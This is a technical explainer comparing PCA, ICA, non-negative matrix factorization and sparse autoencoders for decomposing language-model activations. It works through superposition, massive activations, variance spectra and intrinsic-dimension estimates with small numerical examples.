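# PCA, ICA and non-negative matrix factorization versus sparse autoencoders for language model activations

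## Activations and the decompositions being compared

Principal component analysis (PCA), independent component analysis (ICA), non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are four ways of splitting a vector of numbers into simpler parts. Researchers apply them to the vectors that a language model computes internally, called activations. For each token (a word or a piece of a word), every layer computes an activation of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which depends on the token and the text before it. Nobody can interpret an activation just by looking at its numbers.

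PCA dates from 1901, and ICA and NMF are also decades old. SAEs are small neural networks that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. Since 2023, SAEs have been the usual choice in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks. All four methods return a set of directions and, for each activation, the amount of each direction in it, but they use different criteria to choose the directions.

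### Where activations sit in a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, starts by turning each token into a vector of some fixed width d. In the small models Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, d is 512 and 1,024. Each layer then makes two additions to that vector. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a layer as

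h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

In each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) works on each position separately. Both add their output to the vector at each position, so the vector at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. This running sum is called the residual stream.

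MLP activations are a different set of numbers, found inside the feed-forward layer. The layer multiplies the residual vector by an input matrix, which gives a longer list, and then applies a nonlinear function to each entry. One common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries that come out, a₁, a₂ and so on, are the neuron values. An output matrix W then maps them back to width d:

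MLP(h) = Wa = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

where vᵢ is the i-th column of W. Each neuron therefore adds its own fixed direction to the residual stream, in proportion to its value. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, make use of this: if z is a combination of neurons, Wz is the direction that this combination writes into the residual stream. A decomposition of MLP activations can thus be carried over to the residual stream, although many newer models complicate the picture with an extra gating step before the output matrix.

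### Why directions and not neurons

Individual neurons are often hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning that they are active on several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. There is also no particular reason to expect individual coordinates of the residual stream to be meaningful. No operation there singles them out, so one could rotate the whole space and adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it without changing the model's outputs.

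Researchers look for directions, which are weighted combinations of an activation's coordinates. They hope that a feature, such as "this text is French", corresponds to one direction, and that activations extend further along that direction when the feature is present. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation that holds for some concepts, and they list counterexamples in which a concept occupies several dimensions or depends on a nonlinear computation.

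A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. This can work if features are sparse, meaning most are absent from any given token, because two overlapping directions interfere only when both are in use. If a layer uses superposition, no set of d directions can give every feature its own direction.

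Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, but they can also arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give a toy case with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features that each call for a different next token. If the neuron is on for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it is on for two unrelated features, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favors the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition. Barez and colleagues therefore still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

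### One factorization, five sets of constraints

Take n activations and set them side by side as the columns of a matrix X, with d rows and n columns. Every method here approximates X by a product:

X ≈ DC

Each method approximates a matrix of activations by a product DC. The k columns of the dictionary D are directions in activation space, and each column of C holds the k coefficients, or codes, for one activation. A single activation x is therefore approximated as x ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₖdₖ. PCA and ICA first subtract the mean activation, and most SAEs include a constant vector that does a similar job. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023), Fel, Boutin and colleagues showed, working on image classifiers, that PCA, NMF, SAEs and k-means clustering all minimize the squared error of this approximation and differ only in the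 constraints they put on the product. ICA also produces a product of this kind, but its objective is based on the shape of the codes' distribution.

The constraints matter because different choices of C and D can give the same product. For example, the activation (5, 4) equals both 5·(1, 0) + 4·(0, 1) and 2·(1, 0) + 5·(0.6, 0.8), so two different dictionaries reconstruct it perfectly. More generally, multiplying D by any invertible matrix and C by its inverse leaves the product unchanged, so identifying the directions the model uses requires some assumption beyond low reconstruction error.

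| Method | Dictionary D | Codes C | Number of directions k |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Orthogonal directions that capture the most variance | Either sign, uncorrelated | At most d |
| ICA | Directions need not be orthogonal | Either sign, as independent and non-Gaussian as possible | At most d |
| NMF | No negative entries | No negative entries | Free choice |
| Semi-NMF | Entries of either sign | No negative entries | Free choice |
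| SAE | Entries of either sign | Non-negative, mostly zero, output of a trained encoder | Usually several times d |

PCA finds the direction along which activations vary most, and each later direction captures the most remaining variance while staying at right angles to the earlier ones. Fel and colleagues point out that a property equally present in every activation adds nothing to the variance, so PCA misses it. PCA codes can also be positive or negative, so one component can cancel part of another, as *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018) notes when comparing PCA with NMF. This makes it hard to interpret a component as a part that is either present or absent.

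ICA chooses directions by how non-Gaussian their activations are, rather than by variance. Liu and Han (2026) argue in *ICA Lens* that an interpretable direction should be selective, with activations close to zero on most tokens and strong on a few. Such activations are far from Gaussian. ICA first whitens the data (rescales it so that all directions have equal variance and no two are correlated), which removes the variance differences and correlations that PCA relies on. It then looks for the rotation whose coordinates are least Gaussian. Undoing the whitening generally leaves directions that are not at right angles.

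NMF uses non-negative codes and directions, so parts add up and cannot cancel each other. This requires the data to be non-negative too, but residual-stream activations can be negative. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) therefore uses semi-NMF, which keeps the codes non-negative but lets the directions have entries of either sign. Shafran and colleagues do the same for MLP activations, which also take both signs in many architectures.

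An SAE has the same sign constraints as semi-NMF, but its dictionary is overcomplete, with more directions than dimensions, and it must represent each activation using only a few of those directions. Of these constraints, sparsity matches superposition most directly.

### The sparse autoencoder in full

An autoencoder is a network that reproduces its input after passing it through a middle layer. Ordinary autoencoders have a narrow middle layer and are used for compression. Without a nonlinear step, they cannot reach a lower error than PCA, a classical result cited in *Position* (2025), a paper on SAEs as tools for discovery. An SAE has a wide middle layer, with most of its units at zero for any one input. Researchers often call these units "features", but *Gemma Scope* (2024), which presents a large public set of SAEs, calls them "latents" to distinguish what the SAE has learned from what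 the language model is thought to represent.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, use a simple version. The encoder turns an activation x into codes, and the decoder turns the codes into a reconstruction x̂:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

M has k rows of length one, and b is a list of k offsets. Each row of M serves twice, to detect a direction and to write it back, so the dictionary D is M transposed. Training adjusts M and b to minimize

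‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The squared error term encourages accuracy, the L1 term encourages sparsity, and α sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. The L1 term is the sum of the codes, since none is negative. Penalizing the number of nonzero codes would be preferable, but that number stays constant under small changes, so gradient descent can't use it. The rows must have length one because training could otherwise shrink the codes and lengthen the directions, which would reduce the penalty without making the codes any sparser.

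For example, let d = 2 and let the dictionary contain three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) can be reconstructed exactly from the code (3, 4, 0), which has an L1 norm of 7, or from (0, 0, 5), which has an L1 norm of 5. The L1 penalty therefore favors the code with a single active latent. To produce that code, the encoder first computes Mx = (3, 4, 5). With b = 0, all three latents are active and the reconstruction is (6, 8), which is twice too large. With b = (−4, −4, 0), the code becomes (0, 0, 5) and the reconstruction is exact.

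For the activation (3, 0), whose best code is (3, 0, 0), the same encoder returns (0, 0, 1.8), which uses the wrong latent. No choice of b gives both activations their sparsest code. One remedy is to give the encoder and decoder separate weights. A first encoder row of (1, −1), with no offset, gives 3 on (3, 0) and −1 on (3, 4), and ReLU turns the −1 into zero. Bricken and colleagues use separate weights. Cunningham and colleagues kept the weights tied, partly to save memory and partly because tying leaves no doubt about which direction represents the feature, though they saw some loss of performance from tying on MLP data.

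The L1 penalty has a side effect. It charges for the size of a code as well as for its presence, so it pulls every active code towards zero. In the example, the third latent's best value on (3, 4) is 5 − α/2 and not 5. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this with a TopK encoder, which keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero:

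c = TopK(W(x − b))

Here W is the encoder matrix and b is a constant vector that the decoder adds back. The loss is then just the squared error, and the researcher sets the number of active latents in advance instead of searching for an α that produces it.

Every SAE variant computes codes in one pass, using a matrix multiplication and a cutoff. PCA and ICA need only the matrix multiplication. Semi-NMF has no encoder. Fitting it involves solving for D and C together, and computing the code for a new activation x requires solving a new problem, such as finding the non-negative c that minimizes ‖x − Dc‖² + λ‖c‖₁. Solving this problem would select the right latent for both (3, 4) and (3, 0), which the tied encoder could not do.

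Semi-NMF is hard to scale because it must hold the codes of all tokens in memory. This limited the fit in *DUNE* (2026), which uses semi-NMF as a baseline, to 400,000 tokens, whereas Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations. The stored codes also record which tokens went into each direction, which Shafran and colleagues count as a main advantage of semi-NMF. Bricken and colleagues had a second reason to prefer the SAE's weaker encoder. A more powerful solver might find features that are present in the activations but that the language model could never use, because its own layers are about as simple as an SAE's encoder. Good reconstruction does not settle whether such features should count as the model's own.

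### Reconstruction, interpretability, steering

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against. Chanin (2026) stresses in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that researchers have to rely on proxies instead.

Reconstruction quality is how closely an activation can be recovered from its codes. The usual measure is the fraction of variance explained, which is one minus the ratio of the method's total squared error to the total squared error from always guessing the mean activation. If the two totals are 20 and 100, the method explains 80% of the variance. This figure means little without L0, the average number of nonzero codes per activation. PCA with all d components explains 100% of the variance, but its L0 is about d, so it has simplified nothing. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of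 one by storing a separate direction for every possible activation, but we would learn nothing from that either.

Squared error also weights all parts of the activation equally, whether or not they affect the model's predictions. Researchers therefore also replace the activation with its reconstruction as the model runs and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, reports the result on a scale from zero, the loss when the activation is set to zero, to one, the loss of the unmodified model.

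A component or latent is interpretable if a person can say when it is active. In the automated version of this test, a language model reads passages that activate the latent, writes a description, and then uses the description to predict which other passages will activate it. Sparse probing starts with a concept that someone has already labeled, so it cannot find unlabeled ones. To test for French, for example, one finds the few latents whose average value differs most between French and other text, trains a simple classifier on those alone, and measures its accuracy. High accuracy with a single latent means that the method has captured the concept in that latent. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used sparse probing on individual neurons before others adapted it to SAEs.

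Steering tests whether a direction affects the model's output. The experimenter adds a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs, or sets a latent to a chosen value, and looks at what the model writes. A direction that passes every test of interpretability can still have no effect, because it may track something that the later layers do not use.

Steering also depends on which direction one adds, because the direction that measures a feature can differ from the one that increases it. With the dictionary (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the amount of the second direction is the dot product of the activation with (0, 1.25), but increasing that amount alone requires adding a multiple of (0.6, 0.8). For ICA, Liu and Han distinguish the two as a reading map and a writing map. In PCA they coincide because the directions are orthogonal. Adding a large enough multiple of any direction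 will change the output, often into nonsense, so Shafran and colleagues grade steered text both for how well it expresses the intended concept and for fluency.

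## Running PCA first: the variance spectrum and the dimension of a layer

PCA takes little compute and has almost no settings, so it is a natural first analysis to run on a layer. Its directions may be hard to interpret, but the variances along them show whether activations spread through the whole space or stay close to a lower-dimensional subspace, and whether a few unusual tokens dominate the data.

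### From activations to a spectrum

For n activations of width d, PCA has four steps.

1. Compute the mean activation m and subtract it from every activation.
2. Compute the covariance matrix S, the average of (x − m)(x − m)ᵀ over all activations. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and its other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of S, the directions v for which Sv = λv. There are d of them at right angles to each other, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance of the activations along its direction. Sort them from largest to smallest.
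4. Project each activation onto the directions. Its code on component i is the dot product of vᵢ with x − m.

For example, the four activations (9, 3), (7, 5), (3, −3) and (1, −1) have mean (5, 1), and subtracting it leaves (4, 2), (2, 4), (−2, −4) and (−4, −2). Both coordinates have variance 10, and their covariance is 8. The eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 18, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 2. The first component therefore accounts for 90% of the variance, and the codes of the first activation are about 4.24 and 1.41.

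The variance spectrum is the sorted list of eigenvalues. If two eigenvalues are equal, any two perpendicular directions in the plane spanned by their eigenvectors fit equally well, so PCA determines the plane but not the axes within it. Where a spectrum falls slowly, neighboring eigenvalues are nearly equal, so the individual components can change from one sample of text to the next.

### Two ways to count dimensions

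One way to summarize a spectrum is to count the components needed to reach a chosen share of the variance, such as 90%. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) tracks such a count during training to see how many dimensions of the residual stream a model occupies.

The other common summary is the participation ratio:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_d²)

This is the number of equally active dimensions that would give the same value, as Oskin explains in *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026). It equals d if all directions have the same variance and 1 if a single direction has all of it. In the small example it is 20²/(18² + 2²), or about 1.2. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) gives a form that can be computed without finding any eigenvectors, which is the square of the sum of the diagonal of S divided by the sum of the squares of all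 its entries. In the example, this also gives 400/328.

The two summaries can differ greatly. Suppose a layer's 1,000 eigenvalues are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/1,000. They sum to about 7.49 and their squares to about 1.64, which gives a participation ratio of about 34. Reaching 90% of the variance takes 473 components. Squaring gives the large eigenvalues more weight, so the long tail barely affects the participation ratio, though it holds much of the variance.

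Adding one outlier direction with a variance of 7.49, as much as all the others together, lowers the participation ratio to about 3.9 and the 90% count to 225, although the original thousand directions are unchanged. In general, if one direction holds a share w of the variance, the participation ratio cannot exceed 1/w².

### Measured spectra and massive activations

Real language models have outliers much larger than this. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the first component at every layer of Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model of width 768, using about 66,000 activations from 88 encyclopedia articles.

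| Place in Pythia-160M | Variance on the first component |
|---|---|
| Embedding | 5.0% |
| Layer 0 | 9.8% |
| Layer 1 | 21.0% |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% |
| Layer 3 | 92.7% |
| Layer 6 | 92.4% |
| Layer 9 | 78.1% |
| Layer 10 | 45.4% |
| Layer 11 | 64.0% |
| After final normalization | 6.0% |

When the first component holds 92% of the variance, the participation ratio can be at most about 1.2. In randomly initialized copies of the model, the first component held 4–5% at every layer, so training creates the dominant direction. In the middle layers of other models, Delisle and Tan found that the first component held 70% and 78% of the variance in two Gemma 2 models, 96–97% in GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and the larger Pythia models, and 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

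The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates on a few tokens. They are connected with how attention heads distribute their weights, which must sum to one even when no token is relevant. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes how the weight then collects on a token with little content, called an attention sink. This is usually the first token, because every later token can see it, but it can also be punctuation or another delimiter. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the first token's vector grows abruptly at one layer, and from then on its direction hardly depends on the input. Every text therefore contributes nearly the same huge vector, and the first component points towards it.

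Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that one sufficiently long vector must produce a dominant direction. Their result is about the activations of a single text before anyone subtracts the mean. Let M be the squared length of the first token's activation, R the sum of the squared lengths of the others, and α the average squared cosine between the first activation and the others, weighted by their squared lengths. The leading direction then holds at least this share of the total squared length:

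(M + αR) / (M + R)

Projecting every activation onto the direction of the first one captures M + αR, and the leading direction by definition captures the most, so it captures at least that much. If the first activation is 100 times as long as each of 99 others, the leading direction's share is at least 10,000/10,099, or 99%, even when all the others are perpendicular to the first.

They also tested the cause in Llama 3 8B by removing what the first MLP adds to the first token. The entropy of the spectrum is close to zero when one direction dominates, and it normally falls to 0.02. After the removal, it stayed between 0.4 and 0.5, and the attention sinks disappeared.

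Many papers call lopsided spectra anisotropy, but the word also has an older meaning. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) defines it as embeddings crowding into a narrow cone, so that even unrelated tokens have a high cosine similarity. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) traces the observation to Mu and Viswanath's 2018 work on word vectors, which found a large shared mean and a few top components that encoded word frequency more than meaning. Removing the mean and those components improved results on downstream tasks.

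Activations can lie in a narrow cone, with high cosine similarity to each other, without having a concentrated PCA spectrum. PCA subtracts the mean, so the cosine similarity of the raw activations is a poor guide to the spectrum. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but they point in opposite directions after their mean is subtracted.

### Centring, dropping tokens and normalizing

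Centring cannot remove massive activations, because too few tokens have them to move the mean much. Suppose that ordinary activations have a total variance of 1, and that one token in 100 sits 50 units away from the rest in a fixed direction. The mean moves by only half a unit, but the distant tokens add 0.01 × 0.99 × 50², or about 25, to the variance, so the first component accounts for about 96% of the total. If one token in 2,000 is this far away, these tokens add about 1.25 and the first component's share is about 56%.

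The result therefore depends on how the researcher splits the text into passages. At layer 6 of Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that the first component held 88% of the variance with passages of 128 tokens, 67% with 512 and 33% with 2,049. Passage length may help explain Oskin's results for newly trained models of GPT-2's size, which use contexts of 2,048 tokens, where first tokens are rare. Oskin reports a participation ratio of roughly ten in the middle layers and seventy or more at the last layer. A ratio of ten is possible only if no direction holds more than 32% of the variance.

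One remedy is to leave out the first token. Delisle and Tan refitted PCA on the middle layers of several models after doing this, and again after also leaving out special tokens, such as the marker that some tokenizers put at the start of a text.

| Model | All tokens | Without first token | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
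| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

This works for GPT-2, and for Llama as long as the text begins with the start marker. In Pythia and Qwen, other tokens have massive activations too, so filtering by activation length is more dependable than filtering by position. In Qwen3-8B-Base, discarding activations more than five times the median length removed 0.8% of tokens and reduced the first component's share of the variance at layer 7 from 99.7% to 2.9%.

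Row normalization keeps every token but divides each activation by its own length. Two tokens that were 50 units apart can then be at most 2 units apart. Liu and Han do this before ICA, where it helps the algorithm converge. The last two rows of the Pythia-160M table show a similar effect inside the model, where the final normalization step rescales each activation and reduces the first component's share of the variance from 64% to 6%. But row normalization discards any information in the length, so (1, 0) and (10, 0) become the same vector.

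Even without the outliers, the spectrum is far from flat. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) applied centring and row normalization to activations from a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. The first 50 components explained 47% of the variance on toxic text and 40% on safe text. If all 4,096 directions had equal variance, they would have explained 1.2%.

*Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports higher figures, with 30 components explaining 40–90% of the variance in six models of width around 5,000. Its inputs were short prompts, each with five solved examples and a question. Such similar texts probably vary in fewer ways than ordinary prose, so these figures do not show that 30 components would explain as much of the variance on other text.

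### Intrinsic dimension

All of these counts are linear because they measure how many straight directions the data extend in. Data on a curved surface can be described with fewer coordinates. For example, points spread evenly around a circle have two equal eigenvalues and a participation ratio of 2, but the angle alone locates each point. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point, which is 1 for a circle.

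The usual estimator is TwoNN, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. For every point it takes the distance r₁ to the nearest neighbor and the distance r₂ to the second nearest, and computes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁. If the points have locally constant density in D dimensions, the nearest neighbor is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The inner ball of radius r₂/t makes up a fraction t⁻ᴰ of that volume, so

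P(μ > t) = t⁻ᴰ

Half of the ratios exceed the median, which gives D = ln 2 / ln(median μ). A median ratio of 1.41 means two dimensions, 1.07 about ten and 1.035 about twenty. In high dimensions the two neighbors are almost equally far away, so small differences in the ratio change the estimate a lot. In practice researchers use all the ratios, not just the median. *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation* (2024) plots −ln(1 − F) against ln μ, where F is the fraction of ratios up to μ, and reads D from the slope.

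In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023), Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues applied TwoNN to transformers trained on proteins and images. In three protein models, the estimated intrinsic dimension peaked at about 20, 25 and 32 in the first third of the layers, with higher peaks in larger models. It then fell to between 5 and 7 before climbing again towards the output. In the image models, the estimates peaked at similar values but fell only to about 22.

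In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) found a comparable peak in five language models with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. They took the last token's activation from each 20-token passage and estimated the dimension with Gride, a version of TwoNN that compares more distant neighbors. They checked that the estimates, which were on the order of ten, were stable across a range of distances. In most of the models, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was largely over by layer 20. It shrank greatly when they shuffled the words, and it grew during the training of Pythia.

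*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that dimension estimates peak at 19–22 in six models with widths from 768 to 2,048, or 1–3% of the width. *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (2024) found that the number of solved examples in a multiple-choice prompt made little difference to the estimates in early layers of Llama and Mistral models. From the middle layers onwards, the estimates diverged and were lower when the activations grouped more clearly by answer.

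Researchers disagree on what the peak means. Valeriani and colleagues place the most meaningful representations in the dip after the peak, while Cheng and colleagues argue that in language models, abstract linguistic information first forms at the peak itself.

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, object that the estimates cannot be tracking intrinsic dimension. Nearly all transformer layers are Lipschitz maps, which stretch distances by no more than a fixed factor. Such maps cannot add dimensions, so the true intrinsic dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next. In language models the true value is zero at every layer, because a finite vocabulary gives only countably many possible inputs.

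In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, the distances to near and far neighbors grew by similar amounts in the early layers, which pushed the ratios of those distances towards one and raised the dimension estimates. The curves of these estimates closely followed the entropy of the eigenvalues, so the supposedly nonlinear measure largely tracked how evenly variance was spread across linear directions.

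The proof applies to infinitely small distances, but the estimators work at the spacing of the sample. Consider a ribbon one unit long and 0.001 wide, with sampled points about 0.01 apart. TwoNN estimates its dimension as about one. If a layer stretches the ribbon to a width of one unit, the estimate rises to about two, although the true dimension was two before the stretch. A rising estimate can therefore come from a real change in shape that adds no dimensions.

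These results seem to conflict with the PCA measurements, in which the middle layers are nearly one-dimensional, probably mainly because of the choice of tokens. Cheng et al. and Schulte and Rügamer used only the last token of each text, which excluded the first token and its huge activations.

An intrinsic dimension of 20 also does not mean that 20 dictionary directions are enough, because a curved 20-dimensional surface can bend through every direction of a 768-dimensional space. Schulte and Rügamer show that TwoNN underestimates dimension by more as the true dimension grows.

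### Variance, features and use

The number of features a layer represents can't be read from its variance spectrum. Suppose three feature directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, and each activation is one of them at strength 1, chosen at random. The variance is ½ along both axes, and it would be the same with a hundred evenly spaced directions. PCA returns two components with equal eigenvalues in either case.

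Rare features are also easy to miss. A feature that is present on a fraction f of tokens with strength a contributes f(1 − f)a² to the variance. A feature with strength 10 on one token in 10,000 therefore contributes about 0.01, a hundredth of the variance from a feature that flips between +1 and −1 on ordinary tokens.

A high-variance component does not necessarily carry much information about the text, either. Delisle and Tan predicted several quantities from the first principal component of GPT-2's activations, and then from the rest of the activation. The first component, with about 97% of the variance, explained none of the variation in token frequency and 6% of the variation in the model's uncertainty about the next token. The rest, with 3% of the variance, explained 94% and 60%. The comparison is uneven because it sets one coefficient against 767, but it shows that the low-variance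 components together can contain a lot of information.

The model's predictions still depend on the first component. When Delisle and Tan replaced each activation's coefficient on it with the overall average, the prediction loss of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 2.60 to 4.61. Removing a random direction made no difference. The loss returned to 2.60 when they used the average for each token position instead, so Llama needs only the part of the component's signal that depends on position. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44, and position averages brought it down only to 4.44. This fits with Qwen having massive activations on tokens other than the first.

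Principal components that explain little of the variance can still carry information that a task depends on. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gave language models sequences produced by a hidden Markov model, a random process whose state the observer never sees. The best possible predictor keeps a running set of probabilities for that state. Linear probes needed roughly 64 to 128 components to recover these probabilities well from the activations, and probes on only a few components did worst in the middle layers.

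Leading components sometimes match a meaningful distinction. In *Learning What to Forget*, the first two components accounted for a disproportionate share of the separation between toxic and safe text. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025), removing the top component at layer 12 of LLaMA-7B-Chat changed the format of the model's answers but left their content mostly intact.

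Researchers can directly measure which changes in an activation affect later layers. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) multiplies together the derivatives of all the layers in Llama 3.1 8B to find how a small change to the first layer's input affects the last layer's output. The effective rank of the result, an entropy-based count of directions, was 6.7 out of 4,096. This count is based on sensitivity, and the directions the output is most sensitive to need not be the ones with the most variance. Like the participation ratio, it can also be low when many weaker directions still matter, because a few very strong ones dominate it.

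A broader objection to any method that looks only at one layer's activations, including SAEs, is that the structure it finds may belong to the data and not to the model. Suppose a model receives pairs of numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but processes the two numbers in each pair separately. Its activations will contain the curve, and a good decomposition will find it, although none of the model's computations use it.

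The model's computation can also produce structure that the model never uses. A layer might approximate x² with ten ReLU neurons, whose values the next layer combines into a single number. The neurons' activations vary in several directions as x changes, but the next layer uses only one, and PCA won't necessarily identify it.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) found that SAEs explained about the same fraction of variance in a trained Pythia-70M as in an untrained copy. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has captured something the model learned. The dominant first component and the peak in intrinsic dimension, however, appear only with training. Comparing trained and untrained models still cannot show whether later layers use the structure that arises during training.

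One reply to the objection is that researchers can test directions by steering or, as Delisle and Tan did, by removing a component. These tests can rule out directions that have no effect, but they are less good at confirming that a direction is exactly right, because changing a nearby direction would have a similar effect. Another reply is that a readable account of what the activations contain is useful even if the model divides up the same information differently.

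A third option is to include later computation in the decomposition, for instance by analyzing gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in each activation. In the x² example, the gradient always points along the one direction that the next layer uses, so it identifies that direction immediately. Unlike PCA on activations, this approach requires the researcher to choose which output to differentiate.

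## Checking whether d directions can be enough: the problem of superposed features

PCA and standard ICA return at most d directions, which is too few for a layer in superposition because it represents more than d features. For example, if a layer represents three features in a plane, these methods return at most two directions, so they cannot give each feature its own.

### Three features in a plane

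Let d = 2, and let three features have unit directions 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−½, 0.87), f₃ = (−½, −0.87)

where 0.87 stands for √3/2. Each activation is one of these vectors, chosen at random with equal probability. The mean is zero and the covariance matrix is ½ times the identity, so PCA has no preferred axis.

Suppose one axis lies along f₁. The three features project onto it as 1, −½ and −½, so features 2 and 3 have the same value on this axis. The other axis must then be (0, 1), where the projections are 0, 0.87 and −0.87. Features 2 and 3 differ only in sign there, so a single component represents two unrelated features. A basis with only one axis would lose half of the variance.

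Rotating the axes can't produce a component that responds to only one feature. The three directions sum to zero, so their projections onto any axis do too. A component that isolated one feature would need projections such as 1, 0 and 0, which sum to 1.

Adding a constant makes the linear readout exact if exactly one of the three features is active at a time. Adding ½ to the projection on f₁ and multiplying by ⅔ then gives 1, 0 and 0. But real features are absent from most tokens. An activation of zero lies at the average of the three feature vectors, so the readout must give it the average of 1, 0 and 0, which is ⅓. If 90% of activations are zero and the rest are split equally among the features, the best linear readout explains 69% of the variance of each feature.

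*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, gives a general limit on linear recovery. If N features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, any linear readout from d dimensions leaves at least (N − d)/N of their total variance unexplained. Perfect recovery would require the readout matrix times the matrix of feature directions to equal the N × N identity, but that product has rank at most d. With ten times as many features as dimensions, at least 90% of the variance is left unexplained.

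### ICA on the same example

Whitening only multiplies these data by √2, so everything depends on which axes ICA finds least Gaussian. A common measure is kurtosis, the fourth moment divided by the squared variance, which is 3 for a Gaussian. Along an axis at angle θ to f₁, the fourth moment before whitening is

⅓ [cos⁴θ + cos⁴(θ − 120°) + cos⁴(θ + 120°)] = ⅜

for every θ. The reason is that cos⁴θ equals ⅜ + ½ cos 2θ + ⅛ cos 4θ, and the last two terms cancel over three angles 120 degrees apart. The kurtosis is therefore 1.5 along every axis, and ICA has no more reason than PCA to prefer one.

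These data have light tails, whereas researchers expect interpretable features to be inactive on most tokens and strongly active on a few. Setting 90% of the activations to zero divides both the variance and the fourth moment by ten, which raises the kurtosis to 15. But the kurtosis is 15 in all directions, so heavy tails do not guarantee that ICA can separate the features. Making the features active independently of one another, as ICA assumes, does not help either, because the excess kurtosis is still the same along every axis.

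Many implementations use the average log cosh of the projection instead of kurtosis. By the same cancellation, this average varies with direction only through terms in cos 6θ, cos 12θ and so on. After whitening, it is 0.414 along a feature and 0.410 at right angles to one, a difference that sampling noise could easily hide. With 90% zeros, the values are 0.230 and 0.212, while a Gaussian gives 0.375. In that case, the least Gaussian axis is at right angles to a feature, and its codes for the other two features have opposite signs. ICA requires perpendicular axes after whitening, so even with unlimited data it returns one axis along a feature and one that mixes the other two.

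An asymmetric measure, such as the average cube of the projection, would detect more. This average is ¼ cos 3θ, which peaks at exactly the three feature directions. The data therefore contain enough information to find all three, but only one of two perpendicular axes can lie on a peak.

### Three directions and a threshold

Now use all three directions as the dictionary, and let each code be the ReLU of the activation's dot product with one direction.

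| Active features | Activation | Dot products with f₁, f₂, f₃ | Codes after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (−½, 0.87) | −½, 1, −½ | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | (−½, −0.87) | −½, −½, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
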